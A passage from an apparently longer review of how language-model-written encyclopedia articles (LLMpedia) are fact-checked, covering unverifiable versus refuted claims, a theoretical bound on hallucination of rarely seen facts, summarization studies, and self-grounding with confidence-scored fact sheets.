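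Models can also reach a verdict on a claim when they find no evidence, without reasoning about what a source should contain. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 still tried to assess a claim when the search had returned nothing. With search results, GPT-4 left far fewer of their claims undecided, but it made more wrong assessments as well as more correct ones.

Newer models have the same problem to varying degrees, even with an explicit option to decline. Xu also tested them on the 35 AVeriTeC claims labeled "not enough evidence". GPT-5.6 Terra answered "supported" or "refuted" on 9% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 on 20%, and the open model gpt-oss-120b on 29%. With so few claims, these rates are uncertain. On 50 claims from a second set, which Xu built from Wikipedia revisions, the rates were 38% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 42% for Claude Sonnet 5.

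A stricter judge is not necessarily better. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave judges 300 AVeriTeC claims with only passages that annotators had written for other claims. A 9-billion-parameter model still reached a verdict on 43, labeling 32 as refuted. Its verdicts were not random, since 27 of the 43 matched the reference labels, perhaps because some passages happened to be relevant. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family reached a verdict on only 21.

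When the judges had the proper evidence, the larger model again declined more often, and this time its caution made it less accurate. It gave the correct verdict on 156 claims, compared with 186 for the smaller model. One claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, which matched the reference label, while the larger one answered that there was not enough information. The larger model was more reluctant to decide both with and without the proper evidence, but it was no better at distinguishing the two cases. This suggests that a strict silence rule could also make LLMpedia's judge miss some contradictions, and a validation with so few unverifiable claims would probably not reveal this.

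Software that corrects a judge can be too strict as well. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines a fact-checking system in which a program changes a "supported" or "refuted" verdict to "not enough information" unless the judge's own assessment of the passages backs it up. With small collections of prepared evidence, the system wrongly gave 34 claims this neutral verdict, although it had retrieved all the necessary evidence for 33 of them. The judge had already given the neutral verdict on 15 of the 33, and the program had overruled the judge on the other 18.

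One of those claims was that Labor Day cannot honor workers' contributions. The system found the sentence that contradicts it, and the judge's reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but the judge entered "supported" as its verdict. The program detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which hid the contradiction. On AVeriTeC, these corrections lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 65.0%. LLMpedia's software step cannot have done much damage of this kind, because it changed only about one in 43 refuted verdicts.

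## Why unverifiable claims outnumber false ones, and how many may be true

In the random sample from the later version of LLMpedia, the judge marked about 25 claims unverifiable for every one it refuted. That ratio varies greatly with a subject's distance from Vannevar Bush, whose article started the encyclopedia. Saeed and Razniewski measured this distance in hops, the number of links between an article's subject and Bush, and found two unverifiable claims for every refuted one at hop 1 and 43 at hop 6. The table gives GPT-5-mini's results with Wikipedia as evidence.

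| Distance from Bush | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Hop 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Hop 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Only 58 of the encyclopedia's subjects are one hop from Bush, and 95.9% are at least four hops away, so the random sample comes mostly from the outer hops.

In the first version, the refuted share rose with distance too, from 4.0% at hop 1 to 8.8% at hop 5 and beyond, while the unverifiable share rose from 1.0% to 18.1%. The hop 1 figures come from only ten articles, so 4.0% is about four claims. Starting from hop 2, which had 184 articles, the refuted share rose from 5.4% to 8.8% and the unverifiable share from 6.4% to 18.1%. The unverifiable share rises faster than the refuted share in both versions, but the refuted share rises noticeably only in the first.

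Even in the later version, where the refuted share is low, contradictions became more than twice as common at greater depth among the claims that Wikipedia could settle. At hop 3, the evidence settled about 81% of claims and contradicted 0.7% of those. At hop 6, it settled only 57% and contradicted 1.8% of those. In their companion paper, Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods at greater depth, but a low refuted share does not establish that when fewer and fewer claims can be settled.

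The figures leave out every subject without a Wikipedia page, so falling Wikipedia coverage does not directly explain why 43% of claims at hop 6 are unverifiable either. If the 49% of hop 6 subjects without a page are included and all their claims count as unverifiable, the share rises to about 71%.

The number of hops from Bush is also only a rough measure of obscurity. GPT-5-mini reached the Association for Computational Linguistics in four hops, and Llama reached it in three, through the computer scientist Calvin Mooers. A famous subject with no connection to American engineering can be five hops away.

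### Differences between topics and models

Saeed and Razniewski also had each model write small encyclopedias on three topics in neutral, left-leaning and conservative styles. The table shows the share of claims that were unverifiable in the later version, averaged over the three styles.

| Topic | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil rights movement | 10.9% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
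| Ancient Babylon | 18.8% | 24.6% | 28.4% |
| Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia | 23.1% | 24.9% | 35.1% |

In the first version, the topics and models fall in the same order but the rates are lower, from 5.1% for GPT-5-mini on civil rights to 12.9% for Llama on Dutch colonization. Each figure in the table comes from roughly 180 to 250 articles. If articles vary as much as they did in the test on heavily edited titles, each average has a standard error of about two percentage points. The small gap between GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek on Dutch colonization could then be due to chance, but the 12-point gap between GPT-5-mini and Llama is very unlikely to be.

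In the topic runs, each model follows its own links, so the models are not compared on identical subjects. A better comparison uses the 20,417 subjects that appear among the first 120,000 of all three models. In a sample of 1,000 of these, 99.1% have a Wikipedia page. The later figures for the share of supported claims in this sample are 88.6% for GPT-5-mini, 85.8% for DeepSeek and 79.1% for Llama. In samples from each model's own articles, the shares are lower, at 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5% respectively. Precision dropped by at most 1.1 points between the two kinds of sample, so nearly all of the decline must come from unverifiable claims. The first version reported larger drops in precision, of up to 7.2 points for Llama.

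On the shared subjects, the judge checked all three models' claims against the same Wikipedia pages, so thin pages cannot explain why Llama scored 9.5 points below GPT-5-mini. The models must have written different kinds of claims. Llama is unlikely to just know more unrecorded facts, because Wikipedia also contradicted more of its claims, 2.6% compared with 0.9% for GPT-5-mini, averaged over the three topics. A model that makes more errors in its verifiable claims probably makes more in its unverifiable ones too, which is one reason to doubt that unverifiable claims are nearly all true.

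### The same pattern in claims labelled by people

The low number of contradictions does not depend on LLMpedia's judge. While developing VeriScore, Song and colleagues had three people label 320 claims from language models' answers to varied requests, including biographies and history questions. The annotators saw up to ten Google results for each claim.

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
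| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

There were 15 inconclusive claims for every contradicted one. Because only nine claims were contradicted, the true share of contradicted claims could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 5.3%, but even 5.3% is far below the inconclusive share. All three people labeled 50 of the claims, and all three agreed on 82% of those. A claim counted as inconclusive if no two people agreed on it, but this can have added only a few inconclusive claims.

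This study used different texts and checkers from LLMpedia, and its searches used the claim itself as the query. But its rule for contradictions was similar: a search result had to contradict some part of the claim, so failing to mention it did not count as evidence against it. The study therefore rules out a quirk of one small judge as the whole cause, but it does not show what would happen under a rule that counts some omissions as evidence.

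Conflicting sources accounted for only seven of the 135 inconclusive claims. In those seven, the results both supported and contradicted the same part of the claim. For the other 128, the results did not settle at least one part.

Some of those claims were too vague to check. One was that a systematic review on nicotine and sex differences appeared in a particular journal in 2019, which isn't enough detail to identify the review. Others joined two facts that the results mentioned only separately. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. A page may confirm both the victory and the reputation without linking them.

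Longer claims are harder to verify because every part needs support. If the evidence has a 90% chance of confirming each part independently, it confirms a one-part claim 90% of the time but a three-part claim only 73% of the time. Claims from GPT-4's answers to questions from a forum for simple explanations averaged 12 words, compared with seven for the biographical facts in Min and colleagues' study. LLMpedia prompts its judge to extract single facts, so compound claims should be less of a problem there, provided the judge follows the instruction.

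### Where the unverifiable claims come from

The simplest explanation is that sources on obscure subjects contain little information. A page on a village school may be only three sentences long, which is too little to settle most claims about the school, true or false. The rise from 4% to 43% across hops fits this explanation. So does the comparison between topics, since the civil rights movement has the fewest unverifiable claims and its subjects are the most likely to have Wikipedia pages. With selected web pages as evidence, the later version's unverifiable share was also much higher for subjects without Wikipedia pages than for those with heavily edited ones.

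In the first version, however, a subject's absence from Wikipedia made almost no difference to the share of unverifiable claims when the judge used the same kind of evidence for both groups. Saeed and Razniewski checked 767 articles from that version's random sample against selected web pages and found 23.8% of claims unverifiable. The share was 24.9% for the 292 subjects without a Wikipedia page, which implies about 23% for the rest. This may be because subjects with no usable web page had already dropped out, leaving the better-documented ones. Or the amount of text the judge receives may matter more than how well known the subject is.

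Thin sources matter more because the models write so much. LLMpedia prompts for about 716 words on every subject, however little information the model has about it. The model first generates six or seven section headings and must then write under each. For lesser-known subjects, LLMpedia also prompts for 15 to 30 links, all to proper nouns such as people, places and awards. A model that can recall only two facts about the Ostrey Valley School still has to fill sections on its history, buildings and notable pupils, and to name people and places in them.

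GPT-5-mini's first 120,000 articles averaged 885 words and about 71 links. The default style instruction is to acknowledge uncertainty, but the judge skips hedged sentences, so it checks only claims that the model wrote without hedging.

Some of the added details may be true but not recorded in any text that is easy to find. Song and colleagues examined 40 GPT-4o claims that VeriScore had marked unsupported and found no direct evidence against any of them. One claim was that a commander named Marshall had ensured that a field maneuver in the Philippines went flawlessly. An expert might be able to judge that from a large body of documents, but any single search result is unlikely to confirm or contradict it.

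Even a long, detailed page can also fail to contradict an invented claim. A wrong founding year conflicts with the right one, but an invented pupil rarely conflicts with a list of real pupils, because a subject can have any number of them. The same is true of awards, influences, friendships and visits. False claims of this kind are nearly always unverifiable, whereas true ones have at least some chance of being mentioned on the page.

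The topic runs offer a little evidence that checking against fuller pages catches more errors. GPT-5-mini's refuted share was highest on the civil rights movement, at 1.5%, compared with 0.5% on Ancient Babylon and 0.8% on Dutch colonization. The civil rights movement was also where its unverifiable share was lowest. The other two models do not show this pattern, so it may be an accident of the sample.

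These explanations are compatible, but they imply different things about how many unverifiable claims are true. Sources with little coverage would leave both true and false claims unverifiable. When asked for detail, a model states things it learned poorly or has to guess. Pages are also less likely to contradict an invented claim than to confirm a true one, so false claims tend to be classed as unverifiable.

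### Facts that appear once in training

Theory gives a reason to expect language models to guess wrong about rarely recorded facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied "arbitrary facts", which follow no pattern a model could learn. A birthday is the standard example, because nothing else about a person reveals it. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

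The result relies on a method of estimating the unseen that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the fraction of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how often the model will face a question whose answer it has never seen.

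Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $s$ the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 if the questions are all about birthdays. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the responses it scores as relatively likely and the total probability of those responses in the training distribution. Ordinary training pushes $\delta$ toward zero, since when $\delta$ is large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities could improve its predictions.

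With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 20% minus about 0.5% minus about 1.5%, or about 18%. This is nearly as tight as it could be, because Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to the singleton rate, at most about 20.1% here.

The original form of the result is in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. That paper finds no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear more than once in training, or to get systematic facts such as sums wrong. *Innovation* (2026) restates the bound in terms of "missing mass", the total probability of everything absent from the training data. It puts a calibrated model's error rate at roughly the missing mass, an approximation that improves as the number of unseen statements grows.

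None of this predicts LLMpedia's 30.5%, because the theorem covers false statements, not verdicts, and applies to base models, whereas GPT-5-mini has had further training. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that further training often fails to teach this because the usual tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. A prompt that asks for a full-length article on every subject puts similar pressure on the model.

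The theory suggests that the model will guess mostly about obscure facts. If a single county history gives the Ostrey Valley School's founding year, that year may appear once in the training data or not at all, and a short Wikipedia page may well omit it too. A fact that hundreds of texts repeat is easier for the model to learn and more likely to be in the evidence. The model should therefore tend to guess about the same facts that the evidence omits, so its high precision on claims the evidence can settle is a poor guide to how many of the unverifiable claims are true.

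How often a guess is right depends on the kind of fact. If 50 founding years are equally plausible for a school, a guess at the year is right 2% of the time, while a guess that the school taught arithmetic is almost always right. Unverifiable claims probably include both kinds of guess, along with facts the model remembers correctly.

### Bounds on the share of true claims

Without resolving the unverifiable claims, one can still calculate how much they matter. Let $p$ be the fraction of them that is true. If the judge's other verdicts are correct, the share of all claims that is true is

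$$T = 68.4\% + 30.5\% \times p.$$

Between 68.4% and 98.9% of GPT-5-mini's claims are true, depending on how many of the unverifiable ones are true. If none of them are, almost a third of the encyclopedia's claims are wrong, which would make it useless as a reference work. If all of them are, about one claim in 90 is wrong.

The range widens with distance from Bush, from 94.0–98.0% at hop 1 to 80.3–99.4% at hop 3 and 56.0–99.0% at hop 6. For the first version's random sample, the range is 74.7–90.2%, with a lower upper limit because that judge refuted 9.8% of the claims.

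Errors in the judge's other verdicts would move these limits. In the larger human validation set, the annotator agreed with 87.9% of the judge's 33 "supported" verdicts. If the remaining 12% were actually unverifiable, the lower limit for the later random sample would fall to about 60%. This adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 33 verdicts.

The value of $p$ depends on how much more readily the evidence confirms a true claim than it contradicts a false one. Let $a$ be the probability that it confirms a true claim and $b$ the probability that it contradicts a false one. Assume that it never confirms a false claim or contradicts a true one. The supported share is then $Ta$ and the refuted share is $(1-T)b$. Dividing one by the other gives

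$$\frac{1-T}{T} = \frac{\text{refuted share}}{\text{supported share}} \times \frac{a}{b} = \frac{1.2}{68.4} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

| How many times likelier the evidence is to confirm a true claim than to contradict a false one ($a/b$) | True share of all claims ($T$) | True share of unverifiable claims ($p$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 98% |
| 5 | 91.9% | 77% |
| 10 | 85.1% | 55% |
| 20 | 74.0% | 18% |

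The first row assumes that precision is the same on unsettled claims as on settled ones. The example of an invented pupil on a page that lists real pupils shows why $a/b$ should be above 1. Another reason is that models tend to be most accurate about what Wikipedia covers. If the ratio were about 26, none of the unverifiable claims would be true.

There is little evidence on the ratio. Among the 30 unsupported facts that Min and colleagues examined, 20 looked false, and Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of those 20. That would put $b$ at 65% and the ratio at no more than about 1.5. But those facts were about people with Wikipedia pages, and they came from a system that searched the web before answering. A model writing from memory about an obscure school can invent far more details that no page mentions.

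Saeed and Razniewski interpret the results in two ways. In the later version, they attribute the decline at greater depth to scarcer evidence, not to increasing hallucination. They likewise write in their companion paper that external evidence cannot reach the "long-tail knowledge" the model encodes. Calling these claims knowledge assumes that $p$ is close to 1. Yet in the abstract of the same paper, they describe the claims as either long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination and say that the evidence cannot establish which.

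The abstract is right, since the hop results are compatible with any value of $p$. The best support for the more optimistic reading is that web pages also rarely contradict GPT-5-mini. For subjects without a Wikipedia page, precision against the web was 98.3%, and web pages confirmed five of the six open claims in the computational linguistics example. But such models also learn from web pages, so this check may again favor facts that the model had many chances to learn. It also left undecided 41.8% of the claims about subjects without a Wikipedia page.

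### What happened when researchers resolved such claims

Research on automatic summaries gives some idea of how widely $p$ can vary, because annotators can check other sources for details in a summary that its source article doesn't contain.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had four systems write one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. Three people marked any words the article did not support. Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to decide whether each summary with unsupported words was true. For the best system, which built on Google's language model BERT, 6.6% of the summaries with added information were true. For the weakest system they single out, the figure was 2.2%.

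These figures understate how many individual details were true, because one false detail made the whole summary false, and a summary counted as true only if all three annotators said so. Another system, which the researchers left out of the human evaluation, correctly added that a London mayoral election was in 2016 but named a Conservative politician, "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. Under the study's rules, that whole summary would count as false.

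Annotators found that 73.1% of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists for the same articles also contained details the article did not support. Maynez and colleagues presumed these summaries to be factual and did not check them. If they were right, nearly all the journalists' additions were true and most of the systems' additions were false, although comparing them with the article alone would have put both in the same category. So $p$ depends on what the writer knows, which cannot be inferred from the verdict.

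Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled the 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries that BART, a newer system, wrote of BBC articles. Of these items, 862 were neither supported by the article nor distorted from anything in it. The annotators searched online and found that 441 of the 862 (51%) were true. One article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and BART correctly added his first name and his office as president of the European Commission.

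The annotators counted an item as false if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it. Under a rule like LLMpedia's, they would have counted those items as unverifiable. Some of them may be true, so the share of true items could be higher than 51%.

Checking details one by one explains part of the difference between the two studies. If a summary contains three additions, each with a 51% chance of being true, all three will be true only about 13% of the time. This explains only part of the difference because BART's summaries contained about one addition on average. BART had probably also learned more facts in training than the earlier systems. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, the system with the most general training already had the largest share of true additions.

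By coincidence, BART's items split almost the same way as GPT-5-mini's claims. The article supported 67.7% of them, 1.9% misrepresented it, and 30.4% went beyond it. If half of LLMpedia's unverifiable claims were likewise true, about 84% of GPT-5-mini's claims would be true. If only 6.6% were true, the rate from the earlier study, the total would be about 70%.

Neither figure is a good estimate for LLMpedia. News summaries mostly concern prominent people and events, and a model is more likely to fill in a correct name or title than to know the history of a village school. But GPT-5-mini is far more capable than BART. The first difference suggests a lower figure for LLMpedia and the second a higher one, and neither study shows which effect is larger.

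Checking a sample of LLMpedia's own unverifiable claims would be much more informative. If researchers could determine whether each of 300 randomly chosen claims was true, they would know $p$ to within about six percentage points, and the share of all claims that are true to within about two. But some claims would probably remain unresolved even after a long search. If a third did, researchers could only narrow the share of all claims that are true to a range of about ten points.

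A model's own probabilities may help separate true additions from false ones. Cao and colleagues noticed that BART often gave low probabilities to details it had made up. For each item, they calculated how likely a language model was to produce it without the article as input, and how likely a similar model was to produce it with the article as input. They then used a simple classifier to compare each item with labelled examples on these two probabilities and on whether the item appeared in the article.

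The classifier correctly judged whether an item was true in 91% of cases. About 85% of the items were true, so a program that accepted everything would have been right about 85% of the time. This modest improvement shows that a model's probabilities contain some information about which unsupported details are true, and one can use that information before searching for evidence.

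## How self-grounding works

Self-grounding is an optional step in LLMpedia in which the model lists its scored beliefs about a subject before it plans or writes the article. Saeed and Razniewski didn't use it in any of their large runs, but tested it separately on a smaller set. In that test, the self-grounded articles had fewer refuted and fewer unverifiable claims.

### From fact sheet to article

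The list is called a fact sheet. It contains a short summary of the subject, its other names, and a set of predicate-object pairs. A predicate is a property or relation, such as "founded in", and the object completes it, such as "1904". For our invented school, the summary might be "a village school in the Ostrey Valley" and the only other name "Ostrey School". The pairs might look like this:

| Predicate | Object | Confidence |
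|---|---|---|
| Located in | Ostrey Valley | 0.98 |
| Type | Village school | 0.93 |
| Founded in | 1904 | 0.82 |
| Head in the 1920s | Edith Marlow | 0.78 |
| Destroyed by fire in | 1931 | 0.55 |
| Former pupil | Ida Crewe, a painter | 0.40 |

LLMpedia's threshold is 0.75, so the top four pairs pass. An article based on them could read: "The Ostrey Valley School is a village school in the Ostrey Valley. It dates from 1904, and Edith Marlow was its head in the 1920s." It should not mention the fire or the painter.

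In the first version of the paper, facts that score below 0.75 are "flagged". The later version describes a sheet of pairs that score 0.75 or more and doesn't mention flags. If flagged facts stay on the sheet, the model might still use them in a hedged sentence, such as "a fire may have destroyed the school in 1931". LLMpedia's judge skips hedged statements, so that sentence wouldn't count against the article. If a program deletes the low-scoring pairs, the model could still repeat the claim about the fire while writing. The prompt may instead ask only for facts the model would score at 0.75 or above, which would leave no record of the facts the model left out.

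The prompt for the fact sheet would settle this, but the paper doesn't include it. The article prompts, which it does include, have slots for the subject, length, section headings and editorial stance, but none for a fact sheet. Saeed and Razniewski write on their institute's project page that all code and prompts are public, so the exact wording should be in the released code.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the model may add facts that are not on the sheet. After the sheet, it writes an outline and then a full-length article, which has room for about 160 facts. Our sheet has four usable pairs, enough for two sentences. Real sheets may be much longer, but the model probably also adds other facts. If so, the sheet fixes the main facts, but the model can invent the others as freely as before.

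The software allows a different model for each step, but in practice one model does every step. If a step produces no valid output after several tries, the program drops the subject. That rule would catch a badly formatted sheet, but a sheet about a school that never existed would still pass if it were formatted correctly.

### Scores for links

LLMpedia has another option that is easy to confuse with self-grounding because it also uses confidence scores and a 0.75 threshold. The "calibrated" prompt has the model score every link in the article by how confident it is that the linked person, place or thing belongs to the "semantic neighborhood" of the subject. The score does not rate the sentence around the link, so the model could give Edith Marlow 0.97 because she is closely connected with the school, even if the sentence puts her there in the wrong decade.

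The program discards links that score below 0.75, which affects which subjects get articles later. It does this after the text is finished, so discarding a link doesn't remove a false sentence. Saeed and Razniewski switched the two options on and off independently, so the effects of each can be separated.

### Better recall

During self-grounding, the model does not search or receive any documents. Everything on the sheet comes from the same trained weights as the article, so if the model never learned the school's founding year, any year on the sheet is a guess. Self-grounding can therefore help only by changing which of the model's beliefs reach the article, for example by bringing out facts that the model has stored but would otherwise fail to produce.

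Such facts are common. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they left out the text and asked four questions, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig, or which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either storage task, and as recalled only if it was right more than half the time on each of the four questions.

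The strongest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first, and 11% or 12% with it. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had not stored.

Recall failed most often for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20.1 points for the obscure facts and 11.3 points for the popular ones.

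GPT-5 also recalled more of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text (82.9%) than when it reversed that order (74%). A fact sheet always starts from the article's subject. If the model learned about Edith Marlow's headship from a text about her, it has to recall the fact in reverse when it writes the sheet on the school.

These results suggest that a fact sheet could help most with obscure subjects, where unverifiable claims are most common. But the study covered only subjects with Wikipedia pages, and over 40% of LLMpedia's subjects have none. Smaller models had also stored fewer facts. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts, and the largest had failed to store 23%. GPT-5-mini is smaller than GPT-5, so more of its gaps may be facts it never stored, which a fact sheet cannot recover.

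### Whether related facts help

A sheet could improve recall because one fact makes a related one easier to produce. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking to Recall*, with an experiment that closely resembles self-grounding. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash reason about short factual questions, extracted the facts it mentioned, and removed any that gave away the answer. They then switched reasoning off and asked each question again with the remaining facts as context.

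In one example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it got the answer wrong. Given its own list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. When meaningless text of the same length replaced the list, it named the seventh king.

Across two sets of 1,000 questions, the lists clearly did better than meaningless text and recovered most of the gain from reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues measured that gain by sampling up to 100 answers to each question and estimating the chance that at least one was right. An encyclopedia article is usually written once, so accuracy on a single attempt is more relevant here, and on that measure the content of the reasoning seems to matter less:

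| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single attempt | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think" repeated to the usual length | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The filler sentence contains no facts, yet it produced most of the improvement. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to the extra computation a model does when it has more text to process. On the first question set, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens (word fragments), then declined. A fact sheet also adds text, so part of its effect could come from this extra computation rather than from its facts. A comparison with a meaningless sheet of the same length would show how much, but Saeed and Razniewski didn't include one.

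The recall benefit may also be smaller for an article than for a short answer. By the time the model reaches the fourth section, it already has three sections of related facts in its context, with or without a sheet. When Saeed and Razniewski raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from minimal to low, the precision of LLMpedia's articles fell in every combination of options they tried. They attribute this to longer reasoning introducing speculative detail. An article has room for all of that extra detail, unlike the single answer to a short question.

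### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model can also invent the facts it is supposed to use to help itself. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning, then compared reasoning whose facts were all correct with reasoning that contained at least one error.

| Facts in the reasoning | Correct answers, SimpleQA-Verified | Correct answers, EntityQuestions |
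|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one wrong | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Part of this gap exists because hard questions lead to both invented facts and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question. They plotted each question's success rate after flawed reasoning against its success rate after clean reasoning and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean that errors made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so the gap remained but was much smaller than the table suggests. This comparison still can't prove that the invented facts caused the wrong answers, because the researchers didn't insert the errors.

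They also estimated how discarding the flawed reasoning would affect accuracy. Keeping only attempts that mentioned facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2% on the first question set and from 56.9% to 58.4% on the second. Requiring all the facts to be correct raised it further, to 31.3% and 59.8%. Those last gains depended on a web search to identify the errors, whereas self-grounding relies only on the model's own confidence.

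### Selection by confidence

For the threshold to work, the model's scores have to track the truth. A model is calibrated if 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true, 90% of those it scores at 0.9, and so on. Researchers often measure the departure from this by sorting statements into groups with similar scores. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ statements, with average score $\text{conf}_b$ and true share $\text{acc}_b$, the expected calibration error is

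$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|.$$

Suppose the scores on the school's fact sheet are calibrated. The six pairs have an average score of 0.74, so about 74% of such pairs should be true. The four pairs that pass the threshold have an average score of 0.88. Dropping the other two therefore raises the expected accuracy from 74% to 88%, but it also discards about one true fact on average, because their scores add up to 0.95.

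The model also has to give its false beliefs lower scores than its true ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that scored every fact at 0.85 and was right 85% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.75 would remove nothing. An overconfident model that scores its false beliefs lower can still be useful if someone raises the threshold to suit it.

For self-grounding, Saeed and Razniewski cite *Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian and colleagues (2023), which studies confidence scores, not fact sheets. Tian and colleagues had models including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude answer trivia, science and other questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. These stated scores were usually better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers, often halving the expected calibration error. Having the model list several possible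 answers before scoring them also helped.

Later tests were less encouraging. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. A threshold of 0.75 would remove almost nothing from a sheet scored like that. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI found more mixed results in 2024 with SimpleQA, a question set that Gekhman and colleagues used in a later version. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, which is necessary for a threshold to work, but every model overstated its confidence, and small models did so more than large ones.

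In 2025, Phan and colleagues found that models were severely overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They kept only questions that leading models answered wrongly, so the result is weak evidence of overconfidence on ordinary facts. All these tests used models older than GPT-5-mini, whose scores may be better. A direct test would check a sample of fact-sheet pairs at each confidence level, including levels below 0.75, but Saeed and Razniewski report no such check.

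Even with well-ordered scores, a lower unverifiable share would not necessarily mean fewer false claims. A model probably gives its highest scores to often-repeated facts, which Wikipedia is also more likely to contain. If the school's location appears in hundreds of texts and its 1931 fire in one, the threshold will tend to keep the location and drop the fire. Dropping the fire lowers the unverifiable share whether or not the fire happened.

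### Consistency between sections

In the first version of LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski write that the fact sheet is also meant to reduce "cross-section drift". Without a sheet, the article's opening might date the school to 1904 and its history section to 1911. A sheet gives every section the same year to work from.

LLMpedia's articles may not need much help with this. The model writes the whole article from one prompt that lists all the section headings, so the opening is still in its context when it writes the history section. The problem should be worse in systems that write each section separately.

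Consistency also doesn't make an article more accurate on average. Suppose the model gives the founding year in two places and has a 70% chance of being right each time. The expected number of correct mentions is 1.4 with or without a sheet. If the two mentions are independent, there is a 42% chance that exactly one is right and the article contradicts itself. If both come from the same line of a sheet, they are both right 70% of the time and both wrong 30% of the time. The consistent article reads better and is easier to correct, but it lacks the contradiction that could have revealed the error to a reader.

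### Earlier methods that use the model's own memory

Self-grounding resembles several older methods that have a model write down what it knows before giving a final answer. In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022), Sun and colleagues showed a model a few examples of questions followed by relevant passages. Given a new question, the model recited a passage from memory and used it to answer. It could also recite several passages, answer from each, and choose the most common answer. Across four models and three sets of questions, models generally did better when they recited first than when they answered directly.

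In *Generate rather than Retrieve* (Yu et al., 2022), a large model wrote background documents for each question, and a smaller, specially trained model read them to find the answer. This gave exact matches on 71.6% of questions in TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and 54.4% in WebQuestions, a set based on people's web searches. A comparable system that read retrieved Wikipedia passages scored about four points lower on each. Combining model-written and retrieved documents worked better still. So text from a model's memory can be more useful than retrieved text, at least for questions on popular subjects and with the search tools of 2022. The result is only weak support for self-grounding articles on obscure subjects, such as a village school.

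Neither method scores the recalled text or removes the doubtful parts. A fact sheet breaks the material into single statements, so each one can be rated separately. But a fact sheet has to cover a subject in general, while both methods recall material to answer a particular question.

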